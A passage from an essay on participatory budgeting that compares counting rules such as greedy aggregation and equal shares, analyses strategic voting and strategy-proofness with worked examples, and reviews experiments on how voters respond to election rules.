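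This freedom most disadvantages people who want expensive projects. Fairstein and colleagues noticed that such projects rarely won under equal shares, and suggested that their assumption about voters' benefits might be the reason. If a voter's benefit were proportional to a project's cost, the pool and the hydrant markers would compete on more equal terms. By their rough measure, the two rules did about equally well for voters overall. But for approval and knapsack ballots, that measure, like most of the measures used in Wieliczka, doesn't account for the size of projects.

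Real elections show a similar trade-off. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) compares greedy aggregation with equal shares on ballots from 811 votes, and finds that equal shares tends to fund more projects but less popular ones. In Aarau it funded 17 projects where greedy aggregation would have funded 7. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) defends this, arguing that several cheaper projects can together satisfy more voters than a popular expensive one. That is a good argument for equal shares, but it is separate from robustness, and a city should accept it before adopting the rule in order to choose its ballot format freely.

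None of this recent work tests the advice on real elections. The 811 votes include 613 with approval ballots, 103 with points and 95 with rankings, but each vote used only one format, so a comparison between formats would also compare different cities and projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* changes the counting rule in Aarau but keeps the same ballot. No published study appears to collect two kinds of ballot from the same residents in a real budget vote and count both under equal shares.

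Such a study could use existing votes. Researchers could count the paired K-approval and knapsack ballots in Gelauff and Goel's public data under greedy aggregation, votes-per-cost aggregation and equal shares, and see which rule makes the winners differ least between the two ballot types. The test would be imperfect because only volunteers filled in the second ballot, but the projects and costs would be real.

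The researchers should also work out which projects would win if the city ignored the votes and funded the cheapest projects first. If a rule picks nearly the same winners, its stability is no reason to adopt it.

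## Whether the components stay separate when voters respond to the counting rule

Much of the evidence about counting rules comes from recounting the same ballots under a different rule, such as Alaska's ballots under Condorcet's method or the Warsaw participants' ballots by votes per cost. But people who care about the result may vote with the counting rule in mind, so a different rule might have produced different ballots. Flanigan and Volić call this a legitimate criticism of using instant-runoff ballots to study other methods, as was done to find the 99% agreement with Condorcet methods. They add that candidates might also behave differently.

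### The objection step by step

The objection needs four premises:

1. Voters want to influence the result, and do not vote only to express an opinion.
2. They know roughly how the organisers will count the ballots and how other people will vote.
3. Given that knowledge, a voter's best ballot under the old rule differs from her best ballot under the new one.
4. Enough voters act on this to change the winners.

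If all four premises are true, a recount of the old ballots does not show what the new rule would have produced. The first, second and fourth are claims about people and need evidence, but an invented example is enough to show that the third can be true.

Suppose the budget is 100. Project P costs 100, and Q, R and S cost 50 each. The other voters have given P and Q 10 votes each, and R and S 5 each. Ties go to whichever project comes first in the order Q, S, P, R. One more voter can vote for a single project. P is worth 10 to her, Q is worth 6, R is worth 3 and S is worth nothing.

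| Her mark | Winners under greedy | Value to her | Winners under votes-per-cost | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 10 | Q, S | 6 |
| Q | Q, S | 6 | Q, S | 6 |
| R | Q, R | 9 | Q, R | 9 |
| S | Q, S | 6 | Q, S | 6 |

Under greedy aggregation she should mark P, which then beats Q by 11 votes to 10. Under votes-per-cost aggregation P has no chance, because it costs twice as much as Q and would need twice as many votes. Q is certain to win, and her mark can only affect whether R or S gets the other 50. She should therefore mark R.

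Suppose the city holds the vote under greedy aggregation, and a researcher recounts the ballots by votes per cost. With the voter's mark on P, the recount gives Q and S. If the city had used that rule, the voter would have marked R, and the winners would have been Q and R. The reverse recount is even more misleading. Ballots from a votes-per-cost election, with the voter's mark on R, give Q and R under both rules, so the rule seems to make no difference, even though a real greedy election would have funded P alone.

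The example depends on her knowing the other votes almost exactly. If P had 8 votes from the others instead of 10, she could not make P win under either rule. Her best mark would be R under both rules, and the recounts would be correct.

A voter needs less precise information to gain an advantage under the Method of Equal Shares. Flanigan and Volić note that proportional rules like this one may encourage people to approve only their highest priorities. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, so each has 10. All ten want a library that costs 50, and two of them also want a bench that costs 12. If everyone votes honestly, each voter pays 5 for the library, and the bench's two supporters have only 10 left between them. But if one of those two leaves the library off her ballot, the other nine pay about 5.56 each and the city still builds it. She keeps her 10, the other supporter has 4.44, and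 together they can afford the bench. A completion step might have added the bench even if she had voted honestly. If six of the ten voters leave the library off their ballots, it loses, although everybody wants it.

### Strategy-proofness

A voting procedure is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by voting dishonestly, whatever the other voters do. If a city's procedure were strategy-proof under both the old and new counting rules, and voters knew it, they would have no reason to change their ballots, and the objection would fail.

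Strategy-proofness is a property of a ballot and a rule together. In the single-mark example, the ballot is the same under both rules, but an honest mark for P is the best choice under only one of them. Changing the ballot but not the rule can also change a voter's best choice. Suppose the candidate with the most marks wins. If each voter has one mark, a voter whose favourite has no chance does better to mark whichever of the two leaders she prefers. If she may mark as many candidates as she likes, she can mark both that leader and her favourite.

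It also depends on what voters want. Goel and colleagues prove that a version of knapsack voting is strategy-proof under a particular assumption about this. In their version, the city can fund any part of a project, and each voter divides the whole budget among the projects. Each dollar of a project gets a vote from everyone who would spend at least that much on it, and the city funds the dollars with the most votes. One of their examples has a budget of $10 and three projects:

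| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Overlap with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Second voter | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Third voter | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Result | 3 | 5 | 2 | |

Only the first voter supports the fourth dollar of project 1, and only the third voter supports the third dollar of project 3, so neither is in the result.

Like the welfare result, the theorem assumes that a voter's benefit is the overlap in the last column. If she would spend wⱼ on project j and the city spends zⱼ, her benefit is Σⱼ min(wⱼ, zⱼ). Since her plan and the result both spend the whole budget B, this equals B − ½ Σⱼ |wⱼ − zⱼ|, so she wants the result to be as close as possible to her plan.

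Honesty is then always a best choice, because repeated swaps can turn any other ballot into the voter's honest one without ever hurting her. Every ballot spends exactly the budget, so a ballot that includes a dollar she does not want must also leave out one she does want. Swapping the two takes one vote from the unwanted dollar and gives one to the wanted dollar, which changes at most one dollar of the result. If the unwanted dollar drops out, she loses nothing, whatever replaces it. If the wanted dollar comes in, she gains 1, and the dollar it pushes out was worth at most 1 to her.

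The swap works because each ballot, like the result, must spend the budget exactly. Goel and colleagues give this reason for a weaker theorem that assumes less about benefits. It states that a voter always has a best ballot on which she never gives up a dollar that would win without her vote for one she likes less. Neither theorem holds for K-approval, which limits how many projects a voter may choose, whereas the city is limited by how much money it has.

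When the city must build projects whole, the first theorem holds only approximately. Suppose the budget is 5, X and Y cost 2 each, and Z costs 3. The other voters give them 15, 11 and 10 votes, and ties go to the more expensive project. If a voter who wants Y and Z votes for them, she gets X and Y, an overlap of 2. If she votes for X and Z instead, Y and Z tie at 11, Z wins the tie, and she gets X and Z, an overlap of 3. Goel and colleagues show that a voter can never gain more than the value of one project in this way. That limit is small if the budget covers twenty projects, but large if one project takes 80% of the money.

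Even with divisible projects, voters can gain by coordinating. In another of their examples, four people have $2 to spend. Two of them want to spend both dollars on project a. The third wants $1 each for b and c, and the fourth wants $1 each for d and e. If everyone votes honestly, a gets both dollars and the last two voters get nothing they want. But suppose ties go to projects in the order b, d, c, e, a. If the last two voters both vote for b and d, then b, d and both dollars of a have two votes each, so b and d win the tie. Each of the two voters now gets $1 spent as she wanted. If only the third voter did this, d and a would get $1 each, which would help the fourth voter but not her.

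Ranked ballots do not generally prevent voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use ranked ballots to choose one winner without chance, when at least three candidates can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. The knapsack theorem avoids this result only by restricting the preferences voters can have. Neither theorem shows how often real voters would have an opportunity to gain, or whether they would notice it.

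### Separate choices and connected effects

The objection shows that the components' effects are connected, but organisers can still choose the components separately. A city can adopt a new counting rule and keep its ballot and screen, even if residents then vote differently. Gelauff and Goel's definition requires only separate choices, not independent effects, and the response function rᵢ(E, C, A) already lets a voter's response depend on the counting rule.

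The direct effect of a rule on fixed ballots is also still well defined. Political scientists have separated it from voters' reactions since the 1950s, when Maurice Duverger compared electoral systems. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) explains his terms. The mechanical effect is the conversion of votes into seats, and the psychological effect is that voters anticipate this conversion and abandon parties likely to miss out. Recounting the same ballots under a different rule measures the mechanical effect.

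In the single-mark example, changing from greedy to votes-per-cost aggregation lowers the value of the result to the voter from 10 to 9. Recounting her original ballot lowers it from 10 to 6, a direct effect of −4, and her switch to R then raises it to 9, a response effect of +3. If we change her ballot first, the value falls from 10 to 9 under greedy aggregation, a response effect of −1, and the recount then has a direct effect of 0. The direct effect depends on which ballots are recounted, so anyone who reports a recount should say which rule the voters expected.

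Sometimes only the direct effect matters. When Oakland's registrar found the error in the school board count, the task was to count the existing ballots correctly, so how people might have voted under the faulty algorithm was irrelevant.

Many voters may also not know the rule. Because votes are counted after they are cast, a rule can affect ballots only through what voters believe about it. If the organisers explain the rule on the voting page, that explanation is part of consideration. If a city changes the rule without anyone noticing, it will get the same ballots as before. Researchers could measure how voters respond to a rule by giving two random groups the same research ballot, truthfully telling each group that its votes will be counted under a different rule from the other's, and comparing the ballots.

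Most tactics require a voter to know the rule and have some idea of how others will vote. Without polls or a live tally, residents in a participatory budgeting process can only guess which projects are close to the funding cutoff. They may still follow simple advice such as "don't waste your vote on something everyone else wants".

### Experiments on four election rules

Van der Straeten and colleagues tested whether people adapt to the counting rule under conditions that made it fairly easy. They ran 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal with 734 participants, most of them in groups of 21 or about 63. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20, and each participant was assigned a position on the same scale. Participants earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner in one election drawn at random. Everyone knew how the participants'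 positions were distributed, and the researchers announced the results after each election.

Each group held four one-round elections and four two-round elections, in which the top two candidates went to a runoff if nobody had a majority. Voters marked one candidate on the first-round ballot in both cases, so this comparison comes close to changing only the counting rule. The researchers compared the votes with predictions for three kinds of voter. An honest voter chooses the nearest candidate. A strategic voter chooses the candidate who gives her the highest expected payment, given how the others vote. A voter who follows a rule of thumb chooses the nearest of the three leading candidates. The table shows how often each prediction was correct.

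| Rule | Election | Honest | Strategic | Nearest of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | First | 69% | 54% | 68% |
| One round | Fourth | 45% | 87% | 67% |
| Two rounds | First | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Two rounds | Fourth | 55% | 63% | 76% |

Votes gradually concentrated on two candidates under one-round voting and on three under two-round voting. People therefore used the same ballot differently under different rules, as the objection requires. The strategic percentages cover fewer votes than the others because the theory made no prediction when no single vote could affect the result, which was often the case. The 87% comes from only 263 votes.

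Voters adapted less when the best strategy was hard to work out. For example, a voter at position 7 might face a two-round election in which only the candidates at 6, 10 and 14 have a chance. She earns 19 if the first wins, 17 if the second does and 13 if the third does. If the candidate at 10 reaches the runoff, he will win and she will earn 17. A runoff between 6 and 14 would be a coin toss, worth 16 to her on average. She should therefore vote for the candidate at 10, even though the one at 6 is nearer and may be doing well. When the honest and strategic votes differed, only 19% of moderate voters like her chose the strategic one in two-round elections, compared with 54% in one-round elections. Voters near the ends of the scale, who only had to abandon a candidate with no chance, chose it in 74% and 80% of such cases.

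Some Paris groups also used approval voting or instant runoff. In instant runoff, where working out the best tactic is extremely difficult, participants ranked about 91% of pairs of candidates in their honest order. The approval ballots were honest in the sense that people almost never approved a candidate while leaving out one they preferred. Yet a strategic theory also predicted 87% of the individual approvals correctly. In this theory, a voter approves everyone she prefers to the leading candidate, and approves the leader only if she prefers the leader to the runner-up. With five candidates, a voter usually has six honest approval ballots to choose from, depending on how far down her ranking she approves. A new counting rule could therefore change many approval ballots without anyone misrepresenting their preferences.

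These participants had a clear financial interest, exact information and four attempts at each election. A city's residents vote perhaps once a year on a new list of projects, so the participants' first attempts are probably the better guide to how residents would vote. Under both rules, honest voting predicted more of the votes in those first attempts than strategic voting did.

### What a single mark makes people give up

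The ballot can also affect how much reason people have to think about the count. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, ran three experiments with 5,820 people in electorates of 6, 30 and 1,200. Participants voted on the same payoffs using a single mark, approval and a Borda count. One option had the highest total payoff but divided it unequally. Voters who gained from it would receive 80 or 90 units, compared with 95 from their favourite. Two-thirds of voters gained from it in one setting and one-third in another. The table shows the share of support that the voters who gained from it gave to this option in the groups of six.

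| | Single mark | Approval | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of voters gain | 37.5% | 38.1% | 31.7% |
| One-third of voters gain | 20.0% | 37.7% | 31.2% |

With a single mark, support for the option fell by almost half when fewer people had a reason to vote for it, but it barely changed on the other two ballots. The pattern was the same in the electorates of 1,200, where support under the single mark fell from 19.5% to 12.2%. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier attribute this to people's reluctance to waste a vote. Someone with one mark has to give up her favourite to support a compromise, which makes sense only if the compromise can win. On an approval ballot she can support both.

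The Borda count changes both the ballot and the counting rule, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of the rule. Single-mark and approval voting both elect the option with the most marks, so the difference between them comes from the ballot. Elicitation can therefore affect how strongly voters respond to their expectations about the count.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also calculated who would have won under instant runoff and a two-round system, using rankings that participants gave in a separate task. In the groups of six, the compromise options would have won only 5% to 8% of the elections under either system. The calculation assumes that people would have voted according to their rankings. The results of Van der Straeten and colleagues make this assumption fairly plausible for instant runoff, but less plausible for the two-round system, where only 55% of the votes in the fourth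 election went to the candidate nearest the voter.

This also gives some reason to trust recounts of real instant-runoff ballots, if voters in public elections find tactics as difficult as the Paris participants did. Flanigan and Volić report that tactics such as ranking a strong rival low are not a problem for instant runoff and only a slight weakness of Condorcet methods. Recounts of single-mark ballots are less trustworthy, because voters may not have marked their favourites.

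Participatory budgeting probably falls in between. Residents can usually mark several projects, and several win. Gschwend (2009) finds that strategic voting is less common in districts that elect more representatives, and the same may be true of budgets that fund more projects. But projects differ in cost, unlike seats, so the comparison is only a rough guide when one popular project can take most of the money.

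### If voters have no settled preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that a voter has a preference and then decides whether to report it. Flanigan and Volić observe that classical voting theory treats preferences as fixed, whereas campaigns, media, deliberation and conversations shape them before people vote. Such influence is compatible with the three-part division as long as people have made up their minds by the time they see the ballot.

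A deeper objection is that voters often have not formed an opinion before they vote. A resident who has never thought about street lights may form one only when she has to compare them with a pool on the ballot. The question, the costs on the screen and what she has heard about how votes are counted may all shape her opinion. If people work out their answers this way, we would expect the failures of procedure invariance seen in the road-safety problem.

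How far this is true probably depends on what voters are choosing between. The French voters ordered the candidates consistently across two ballots, so they seem to have had fairly stable opinions about well-known politicians. Opinions about 20 unfamiliar projects are likely to be less stable, as the Zurich students' changing selections suggest.

If a voter has no preference before she sees the ballot, there would be no honest ballot to compare hers with, as strategy-proofness requires. An inferred knapsack ballot might still predict what she would select on a knapsack screen, but it could not reveal what she wanted beforehand. The boundary between elicitation and consideration would also become less clear, because the test for it assumes a patient voter with settled opinions. For a voter without settled opinions, a request to rank by value for money and a reminder to think about costs may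 have much the same effect.

Aggregation remains a separate component, because a recount depends only on what people marked, wherever their opinions came from. The response function also remains valid, since its definition doesn't require a true ballot behind each vote. An experiment that randomly assigns formats or displays can therefore still measure how they change the votes.

But the experiment could no longer show which format captured voters' opinions more accurately. An organiser choosing between K-approval and knapsack would need another standard, such as whether residents had considered the costs or whether they still agreed with their votes a month later.
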